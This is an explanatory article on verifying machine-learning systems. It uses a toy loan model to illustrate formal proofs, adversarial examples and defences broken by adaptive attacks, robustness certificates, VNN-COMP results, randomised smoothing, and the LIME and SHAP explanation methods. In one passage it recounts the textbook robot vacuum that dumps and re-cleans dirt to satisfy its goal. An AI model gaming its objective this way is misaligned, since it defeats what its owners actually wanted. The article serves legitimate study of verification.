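# Technical tools for verifying AI systems: interpretability, robustness, simulation and monitoring

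## What has to be checked when behaviour is learned

Verifying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means gathering evidence that it meets a stated requirement. This evidence can range from test results to a mathematical proof. Most current AI systems are built with machine learning, in which a computer learns its behaviour from examples, and researchers have developed four kinds of technical tool for checking them. Interpretability methods show what inside a model, or in its input, produced an output. Robustness tests and proofs examine how well a model performs when its inputs change, either by chance or deliberately. Simulation runs the system in an artificial or replayed setting to learn how it would behave in use, and monitoring tracks the system once people are using it.

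All four substitute for methods that work on ordinary software. A programmer who writes a payroll program knows what it should pay a given employee, so a tester can run a case, compare the result with the expected figure and, if the two differ, read the code to find the faulty line. Where failure would be very serious, engineers can also use formal verification, which aims to prove that a system has a required property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists the three things it needs, which are a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ that the system should have. A verifier program then determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it does not, the program normally gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the same task as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the system,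 P is the property and ⊨ means "satisfies".

The approach has worked on serious programs. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) cites seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). seL4 has been mathematically checked against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

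### A lending model with four numbers

Machine learning replaces rules written by a programmer with numbers learned from examples. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a function, such as one that outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The weights and constants are the model's parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model's outputs better match the known answers to many examples. Developers then try the trained model on test data, which are examples kept out of training. The share it gets right is its test accuracy.

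A single neuron makes a working, if crude, lending model. Suppose a bank puts each applicant's income, credit history and existing debt on a scale from 0 to 1, with a higher history meaning a better record. The model computes

score = 2 × income + history − debt − 0.5

and approves the loan when the score is above 0. An applicant with income 0.6, history 0.5 and debt 0.4 scores 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.8 and gets the loan. The weights 2, 1 and −1 and the constant −0.5 came out of training on the bank's past loans. No loan officer chose them.

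### Where ordinary checking breaks down

The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but nobody knows who they are when they apply, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the oracle problem as the situation in which checking a test result is extremely difficult or impossible. Some ordinary programs have this problem too, and *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) cites work on such "non-testable" systems from 1982. In machine learning the problem is normal, because the outputs are predictions for which no one wrote down expected values. A system that goes on learning can also give a different answer to the same input later.

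Testers have partial substitutes for the missing oracle. They can run several systems that serve the same specification and look for disagreements, but that multiplies the cost, and separate systems can share the same error. When they don't know the correct output, they can also check whether it changes as it should when the input changes. For example, more debt, with income and history unchanged, should never turn a refusal into an approval. The loan model passes this check because debt enters the score with a minus sign. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, treats such checks, called metamorphic relations, as a stand-in for the oracle. They catch some errors, but the bank cannot tell from them whether our applicant's 0.8 was the right score.

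Perception is harder still. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and they suspect that nobody can write a specification for some learned components. They propose specifying the whole car instead, for instance by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement does not refer to any learned component and is easy to state, but it is harder to prove because whether the car keeps its distance still depends on what the learned component recognises.

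Reading the program does not help much either. Anyone can see that income counts double in the loan model, but the networks in practical use contain millions of parameters (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Auditable AI Systems*), and today's large language models have billions. Hardly any of these numbers has a meaning that a reviewer could object to. The code around them may also be free of errors while the fault lies elsewhere. *Machine Learning Testing* lists the data, the learning program and the software framework as separate places where a bug can occur.

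A computer could easily test the loan model on every possible applicant, because in steps of 0.01 there are only 101 × 101 × 101, or about 1.03 million. But even a tiny greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images, which is too many for any computer to test. Every test set for a model that takes such pictures is therefore a sample, and gives little assurance about rare inputs it misses.

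The conditions in which a system operates can change after release. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025), a draft specification from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers have tested on roads full of human drivers. As more self-driving cars join the traffic, the roads become less like those in the tests, and it becomes hard to know in advance what result a test should give. Drift is the general term for a change in a system's inputs or in how they relate to correct outputs. Seshia and colleagues describe a related problem in specifying E, the model of the environment, for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list all the variables E should contain, and an E that allows for too much produces so many spurious bug reports that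 verification becomes useless.

### Verification and validation

A system can meet its requirements and still be the wrong system. Russell and colleagues put the two matters as questions that an engineer might ask: "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" The first is verification. The second they call validity, and the usual engineering word for checking it is validation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) defines both as confirmation by objective evidence. Verification confirms that a system fulfils its specified requirements, and validation that it fulfils the requirements of a particular intended use. (Machine-learning practitioners also speak of "validation data", the examples with which they choose between candidate models. That is a different sense of the word.)

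Sources differ on how much evidence verification requires. Russell and colleagues mean proof, or something close to it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) uses the term more loosely, to mean showing through arguments and evidence that a claim is likely or unlikely to be true, with proof as the strongest form. The looser sense suits AI better because few interesting claims about a large network can currently be proved.

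The loan model is small enough for us to prove whether it meets a requirement. It fails the requirement that nobody without income gets a loan, because an applicant with income 0, history 1 and debt 0 scores 0.5, and the model approves any score above 0. A weaker requirement is that nobody with no income and a history of 0.5 or less gets a loan. The highest score such an applicant can get is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, with a history of exactly 0.5 and no debt. This proves, without testing any applicants, that the model refuses all of them.

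Russell and colleagues give the common form of these theorems: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified system can still go wrong if φ is false in the real world. The proof about the loan model assumes that all inputs lie between 0 and 1. If the bank records an overpaid credit card as a debt of −0.2, an applicant with that debt, no income and a history of 0.5 scores 0.2 and gets the loan.

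The requirement ψ may also be wrong. Russell and colleagues take an example from a textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is tasked with cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again, although the owner wanted a clean floor. No proof can guard against this kind of error, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check the requirement against.

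### What 97% accuracy leaves open

Suppose the loan model gives the right answer for 97% of the past loans in the bank's test data. This suggests that the model will do about as well on similar applicants. The bank still has four questions to answer: what produced a particular output, which input the model handles worst, what would happen in use, and what is happening now.

Interpretability is the tool for the first of these. Accuracy counts the model's right answers but doesn't show how it reached them. If income and credit history nearly always match in the bank's records, a rival model that ignores history and uses the score 3 × income − debt − 0.5 would make almost the same decisions on the test data, with almost the same accuracy. But for a new applicant with income 0.2, history 0.9 and debt 0.5, the original model gives a score of 0.3 and approves her, while the rival gives −0.4 and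 refuses. If she asks why, the bank needs to know what its model computes, which the 97% accuracy doesn't show.

Test data also come from whoever happened to apply, but a person who wants a loan has some choice in what to write on the form. Somebody with income 0.3, history 0.4 and debt 0.52 scores −0.02. If he overstates his income as 0.32, the score rises to 0.02 and he gets the loan. An adversarial example is an input that somebody alters on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. With image models, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. A model could in principle be right on 97% of honest inputs and wrong on every tampered one. Accuracy is an average over the usual inputs, so robustness work looks instead for the worst input within some limit.

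Simulation deals with what would happen in use, where the model's decisions alter its later inputs. The test data treat each application as a single event. Suppose that each loan adds 0.3 to the debt of the applicant who scored 0.8. He returns with a debt of 0.7, scores 0.5 and gets a second loan. He then returns with a debt of 1.0, the highest the scale allows, scores 0.2 and gets a third. His recorded debt can't rise any further, so the model will never refuse him as long as his income and history stay the same. A short simulation of repeat borrowing would quickly reveal this, but a test set of separate past loans could easily miss it.

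Finally, the 97% figure was measured on past data. If interest rates rise, people with the same three numbers will find it harder to repay, but the model will keep approving them because its weights have not changed. Rerunning the old test would still give 97%, since the test data have not changed either. Only monitoring with fresh data can show whether current borrowers are repaying.

Auditors have run into the same gap. Berghoff and colleagues drew on talks at their October 2021 workshop to score how well an examiner could audit various aspects of an AI system. Traceability, risk management and, in part, performance scored highest, since methods from classical auditing largely carry over to them. Most of the remaining work was in security, safety, robustness and interpretability. Berghoff and colleagues admit that they based the scores on experience and intuition, and the scores date from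 2022, so the ranking deserves more attention than the numbers.

### How the international standards group the methods

These four tools all fit within the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing, though not under four separate headings. Part 2, published in November 2025, adapts an existing family of software-testing standards. It adds data quality testing, for the data behind a model, and model testing to the usual levels of testing, which run from single units of code to user acceptance. It also calls for the initial model tests to be repeated periodically once the system is in production.

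ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Part 8 will cover systems that generate text in reply to text. Singapore proposed Part 8, and the committee was considering it at its April 2026 meeting, as IDM reported in *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

Part 3 covers verification and validation, and it has moved slowly towards approval. National bodies had until September 2025 to vote on the final draft, which went back to committee in October. ISO/IEC registered a second final draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026. Both drafts list three groups of methods: formal methods, simulation and evaluation. The 2025 text presents them as a complement to testing.

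Simulation thus has its own heading, partly because first trials of a self-driving car on real roads are dangerous and rarely produce the unusual cases that matter. Under evaluation, ISO/IEC put accuracy benchmarks, drift detection, ongoing monitoring, and SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining single outputs. Explaining why one applicant was refused and detecting that the population of applicants has changed are different tasks that need different data, so the shared heading is a poor guide to what a given piece of evidence establishes.

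Formal methods come closest to establishing how a system behaves on its worst input. The 2025 draft gives the example of an image classifier that recognises a dog in a photograph and should still output "dog" for any slightly lighter or darker version of it. Proving even basic properties of this kind is computationally hard (NP-hard) for deep neural networks, and the known exact methods scale poorly to larger networks. A verification method is sound if a property really holds whenever the method reports that it does, and complete if the method confirms every property that holds. The methods that scale best are sound but incomplete. They analyse a simplified version of the network, so they sometimes fail to confirm a property that is true.

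## Small input changes that defeat a model, and proofs against them, 2013 to 2026

An applicant who overstates his income by 0.02 can turn the loan model's refusal into an approval. Image classifiers have the same weakness. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for a small change that would make it wrong. They found one for every network and picture they tried, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. One of the networks was AlexNet, which had won the leading image-recognition contest of 2012. Across 64 photographs, the changes that misled it averaged less than two of the 255 steps of brightness that a pixel can take. AlexNet classified every altered photograph in the paper's illustration as an ostrich, though a person can hardly tell them from the originals.

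Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that a person could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. An ordinary test set would therefore not reveal the problem, because the inputs that cause these errors almost never turn up by chance, even though they are very close to normal ones.

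Other networks also misclassified the digits altered to target one network, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair of networks. Some of the effect remained even when the two networks were trained on entirely different examples. A developer therefore can't rely on keeping a model secret, because an attacker can prepare inputs using their own model.

### Why small changes add up

Researchers first guessed that deep networks were vulnerable to small input changes because they were extremely nonlinear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was instead the networks' largely linear behavior, and the loan model shows why. They allowed every input to change at once, but none by more than a limit ε (epsilon). Lowering income by ε lowers the loan score by 2ε, and the worst changes in history and debt lower it by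 ε each, so the score can fall by at most 4ε. The applicant who scored 0.8 is therefore certain of approval for any ε below 0.2. At ε = 0.2, the worst case is an income of 0.4, a history of 0.3 and a debt of 0.6, which scores exactly 0, and the model refuses him.

The 4 is the sum of the sizes of the three weights, and this sum grows with the number of inputs. Take a model with 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1. If every input moves by 0.01 and all the changes push the score the same way, the score moves by 10. If every input moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.3. An image classifier has thousands of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers deliberately build networks to behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train.

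"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested an attack derived from the argument that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. When the attack changed the pixels of MNIST digits by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on a mixture of normal and altered digits, a method now known as adversarial training, reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%. This contrast fits the linear explanation well, but the success of a linear attack does not prove that linearity is the only cause.

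### Training against the worst case

The network that made 17.9% errors had faced only one quick kind of attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from the result they wanted and wrote it as a single problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct label. S is the set of permitted changes, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than ε, and δ is one such change. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is the average over the data. The inner part searches for the change that most increases the loss on each input. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. Ordinary training is the same problem without the inner part.

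A very small value of the inner maximum would guarantee that no permitted change misleads the model. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so training uses an attack program to estimate it. Mądry and colleagues tested the estimate by repeating the attack's search 100,000 times from random starting points on several images. The highest losses it found were very similar each time. They conjectured that no attack using the same kind of information would do much better, but acknowledged that an isolated change with a much higher loss could still exist.

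Mądry and colleagues ran their main test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε set to 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. With ordinary training, their network classified 95.2% of normal test images correctly. With adversarial training, that figure fell to 87.3%, but the network also classified 45.8% correctly under the strongest attack they tried, a measure researchers call robust accuracy. On the much easier MNIST digits, robust accuracy was 89.3% and ordinary accuracy 98.8%. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against the strong attack put every image in the same class.

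Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under the attacks tested. A better attack can only lower it, so the true figure may be well below the published one.

### Defences that failed under better attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None of the nine came with a proof, but all were said to withstand an attacker with white-box access, meaning full access to the network's internals. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients. A gradient shows how the output responds to a slight change in each input, and most attack programs use it to direct their search. The seven defences made the gradient useless to these programs but did not remove the adversarial examples. Using attacks designed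 for each defence, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the original papers' limits on input changes.

The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to their published figure, and the other kept 15% at about half the ε.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. After 2018, papers on new defences increasingly included such attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and defeated them all, although the inventors of each had attempted an adaptive evaluation. They had picked the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but it shows that a research team's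 failure to break its own defence is weak evidence that the defence works.

Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that a black-box attack, which sees only inputs and outputs, does better than a white-box one. Other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of these signs as sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the signs don't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had warned that they might not.

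A standard test helped more. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 defended models. They found that published figures often overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now applies AutoAttack to every model it lists. It also invites adaptive attacks from outsiders, because developers could otherwise tune a defence to the four standard attacks. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and they can't be standardised because they have to be different for each defence.

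By this measure, robustness has improved substantially since 2017, but it still comes with a loss of ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 robust models on the leaderboard. The best model for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. Changes that a person would barely notice still defeat it on about 18% of the images, on top of the 6.4% that it gets wrong without any change. Its ordinary accuracy is 5.9 points below the best reached by any model without robustness training, but this gap overstates the loss due to robustness because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared models of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Individual papers rarely report this loss because they do not usually state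 what the same network would achieve with ordinary training.

Athalye and colleagues explained that attackers kept winning because an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender must show that no method can. Testing cannot show this, however many attacks a defender tries, but a proof can. This made certificates attractive. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no input change within a stated limit alters the model's output.

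### Bounding what a network can do

The calculation that guaranteed the loan for ε below 0.2 was a certificate. The task has the same form for a larger network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes it as showing that no input in a given set produces an output in a given set of unsafe outputs. This is harder for larger networks because the whole set of inputs must be followed through many layers.

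Suppose the bank divides the loan calculation between two neurons:

a = 3 × income + history

b = income + debt

score = a − b − 0.5

The scores are the same as before. Each neuron also applies a function called ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0. ReLU has no effect yet because a and b can't be negative here.

For the applicant with an income of 0.6, a history of 0.5 and a debt of 0.4, a is 2.3 and b is 1.0. The simplest bounding method computes a range for each neuron separately. If no input moves by more than ε, a can fall to 2.3 − 4ε and b can rise to 1.0 + 2ε, so the score cannot fall below 0.8 − 6ε. This certifies approval for ε below about 0.133. The method is sound but incomplete, since it fails to confirm approval at ε = 0.15, although we know from the direct calculation that approval is certain there. The bound is too cautious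 because it lets income be low in a and high in b at the same time.

A better method keeps track of what the neurons share. Many verifiers represent a set of values as a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a centre point with a number of directions, along each of which one may move by any amount between −1 and 1. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be such amounts for income, history and debt. Then

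a = 2.3 + 3εe₁ + εe₂

b = 1.0 + εe₁ + εe₃

score = 0.8 + 2εe₁ + εe₂ − εe₃

The income terms now partly cancel, as they should, and the lowest possible score is 0.8 − 4ε, which is exact.

If a neuron's sum can be either negative or positive, ReLU bends the set of values, and a zonotope that encloses the bent set also includes extra points. The verifier can avoid adding these points by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the sum is negative and one where it is positive. Each case is linear, but every split can double the work. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

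### From aircraft networks to VNN-COMP

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general verification problem is NP-hard, but they still got exact answers for a useful system, ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. An experimental version uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, to turn five numbers, including the distance and speed of another aircraft, into one of five pieces of advice. One requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It puts off splitting each neuron into separate cases for as long as it can, and in practice it has to split only a small share of them. Katz and colleagues proved some requirements and found counterexamples to others, though some runs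 took hours. The proofs cover a range of flight situations, which makes them more useful than a certificate that covers only the inputs close to a single test input.

The same networks are now easy to verify. An annual contest, VNN-COMP, has compared verification programs since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, whose time limits totaled six hours. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Programs earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

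The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reported its fourth consecutive win. The program quickly computes linear bounds for all neurons on a graphics processor and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose. In 2026 it solved 94% of the main-track problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

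The results of α,β-CROWN on five sets of problems show where verification is strong and where it struggles:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
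| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG16 is more than 10,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, so the progress since 2017 is real. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG16 problems concern particular photographs, and some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny by comparison, with two or three layers, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of 200 problems open at ε = 1/255. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply values that all depend on the input, and such products are harder to bound than ReLU. (The team that proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems had removed the easiest cases, so these success rates understate what the program can do on typical images.)

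Proofs are still far from covering full-size language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies certificates to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The certificates cover attention, the step in which the model weighs earlier words against one another, but only in the first two layers and for five sample texts. They do not cover the model's final output.

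The contest's organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they accept a proof unless a rival program produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and got full marks. Those results may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose a faulty verifier. Elsewhere in the contest, the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers, the fourth-placed NeuralSAT for 94 and α,β-CROWN for one.

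Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its numbers, so the two can disagree about inputs very close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate checker can confirm. Until then, a certificate depends on the correctness of a large, complicated program.

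### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works for networks of almost any size or design because it doesn't require analysing the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) set out the form that researchers now use. The method makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't much change how often the network gives each answer.

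Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. Then the vote stays the same for any change shorter than

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. R limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all inputs, whereas ε limits the change to each input separately.

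With σ = 0.25, the loan model approves about 90.4% of the noisy copies of the applicant who scored 0.8 and refuses 9.6%. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.31 and −1.31, so R is 0.125 × 2.61, or about 0.33. For a linear model, this is exactly the distance to the nearest refusal, which the applicant reaches if his income falls by 0.27, his history falls by 0.13 and his debt rises by 0.13. For a neural network, the true distance may be larger, because the formula uses only the network's approval and refusal rates on the noisy copies.

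The certificate, however, applies to the vote and not to the original network, so the developer has to deploy the slower, noisier system. The probabilities are also estimates, so a certificate can be wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. A larger σ allows a larger radius but hides more of the image, which lowers the network's accuracy.

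On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their system gave a correct, certified answer for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. This was a large advance because exact verifiers could not handle such networks at all. But the guarantee is narrow. An image of the usual size has 150,528 colour values, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by only a third of one brightness step.

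For the same model and the same limit on input changes, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change, and robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A wide gap between the two means that either the attack or the proof method is weak, but the developer cannot tell which from these figures alone.

### Guaranteed safety and the property on paper

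*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee well beyond pixels, as a basis for the safety of AI in general. Its co-authors include Szegedy, Russell and Seshia, as well as Barrett, who helped to create Reluplex. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. Since a world model can include chance, the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

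The history of image defences is the best support for this proposal, because no future attack can overturn a correct proof. Checking a proof is also usually far easier than finding one, so people could use a proof written by an untrusted AI system as long as they trusted the checker.

The main objection is that a certificate covers only the property someone has specified. The VGG16 proofs hold for bounded pixel changes to the contest photographs, but do not cover fog, a different camera angle or a new photograph. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to every other type. How the size of a pixel change is measured can also matter. Athalye and colleagues note that training with a cap on the change to each pixel gives only limited protection when the cap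 is on the overall length of the change instead.

The law does not supply the missing property either. Owotogbe and colleagues observe that the European Union's AI Act requires "an appropriate level" of robustness from high-risk systems, but that such rules do not by themselves specify what an auditor should test. Software can help with part of this work. NASA's FRET, one of the programs presented in Agogino's *AI Verification Tools*, turns requirements in ordinary language into formal ones. But somebody still has to know what to require, and a requirement such as "give no dangerous advice" has no agreed formal meaning.

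The gap is wider for language models, because even the set of inputs is hard to describe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows how quickly the number of possible texts grows with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces, and a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. Proof becomes practical only when a compact rule describes the permitted inputs, and people trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards do not follow such a rule.

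Supporters of proof can reply that the property being proved need not describe everything inside the system. Agogino's slides propose requirements for the whole system even where its perception component is too complex to specify, much as Seshia and colleagues suggested for the self-driving car. This reply is good for machines whose safety depends on distances, speeds or temperatures, but much weaker for a general assistant, whose harmful effects depend on what people do with its answers. For general assistants, the proposal is still a research programme.

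VNN-COMP includes a small working example with all three parts of the framework. The task is to prove that a neural network controlling a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, will bring it back to a stable state. The specification is a standard mathematical condition for stability, and two of the verifiers solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The world model is also a small neural network, which the proposers trained to approximate the motion of a simplified, two-dimensional drone. The 68 proofs hold for that approximation, and verifiers can't make the measurements needed to tell how well they carry over to a real drone.

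## Explaining single decisions, 2016 to 2026

A certificate can guarantee that no small change will reverse an applicant's loan approval, but it doesn't show why the model approved him. An explanation is a statement of why a model gave a particular output, usually in terms of its inputs. The loan model's formula is short enough to serve as its own explanation, but a large network's is not, so researchers have written programs that explain one decision at a time. A bank that relies on such a program needs its explanations to be faithful, meaning that they match what the model computed and don't merely look sensible.

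### Fitting a simple model around one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple, readable model to a complicated model's behaviour near a single input, rather than describing the whole model. LIME needs only black-box access.

For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the model on all of them. Copies that resemble the original get more weight than copies with most of the picture missing. LIME then fits a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a fixed number of patches, such as ten. The explanation consists of those patches and their weights in the linear model. For a text, LIME removes words instead of patches. In symbols, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

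L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model and πₓ weights each altered copy by its closeness to x. L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted copies, and Ω adds a penalty when g is too complicated to read.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that explanations can reveal flaws that test accuracy misses. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of the test messages right. But LIME's explanations featured words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned-up messages reached 69.0% on the web pages, even though it did worse on the original test, at 88.6%.

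"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, also tested whether its explanations were faithful, using models simple enough to show which words each decision could depend on. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. This is weaker evidence about large networks, because no linear model can match a network that is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. LIME can, however, measure how well its linear model fits.

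### Sharing out the score

LIME's results depend on settings its designers chose by judgement, such as how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less like the original. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced these choices with a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Their method, SHAP, treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for this applicant and a base value. The base value is the output to expect for someone about whom the bank knows nothing.

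The inputs join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it joins. That change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. f(S) is the expected output when the bank knows only the inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

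The applicant has an income of 0.6, a history of 0.5 and a debt of 0.4, and each input is held at a baseline of 0.5 until its actual value is added. The base value is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Income is 0.1 above the baseline and has a weight of 2, so it contributes +0.2. History equals the baseline and contributes 0. Debt is 0.1 below the baseline and has a weight of −1, so it contributes +0.1. Together these contributions raise the score from 0.5 to 0.8.

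The order in which features are added makes no difference here because the model is linear. But if the bank adds a bonus of 0.3 for anyone with an income above 0.55 and a debt below 0.45, the bonus counts toward whichever of the two features is added later. Each is later in half of the orders, so SHAP splits the bonus equally, and the contributions become +0.35 for income and +0.25 for debt.

Lundberg and Lee based their case for Shapley's rule on three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value and the contributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent input gets a contribution of zero. Consistency means that an input's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes in a way that maintains or increases that input's effect for every combination of the other inputs. They proved that, for a given treatment of missing inputs, Shapley's rule is the only additive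 rule with all three properties.

That choice still matters a great deal. If the bank measured from a history of 0.3, the same applicant's history would contribute +0.2 instead of 0 in the same model.

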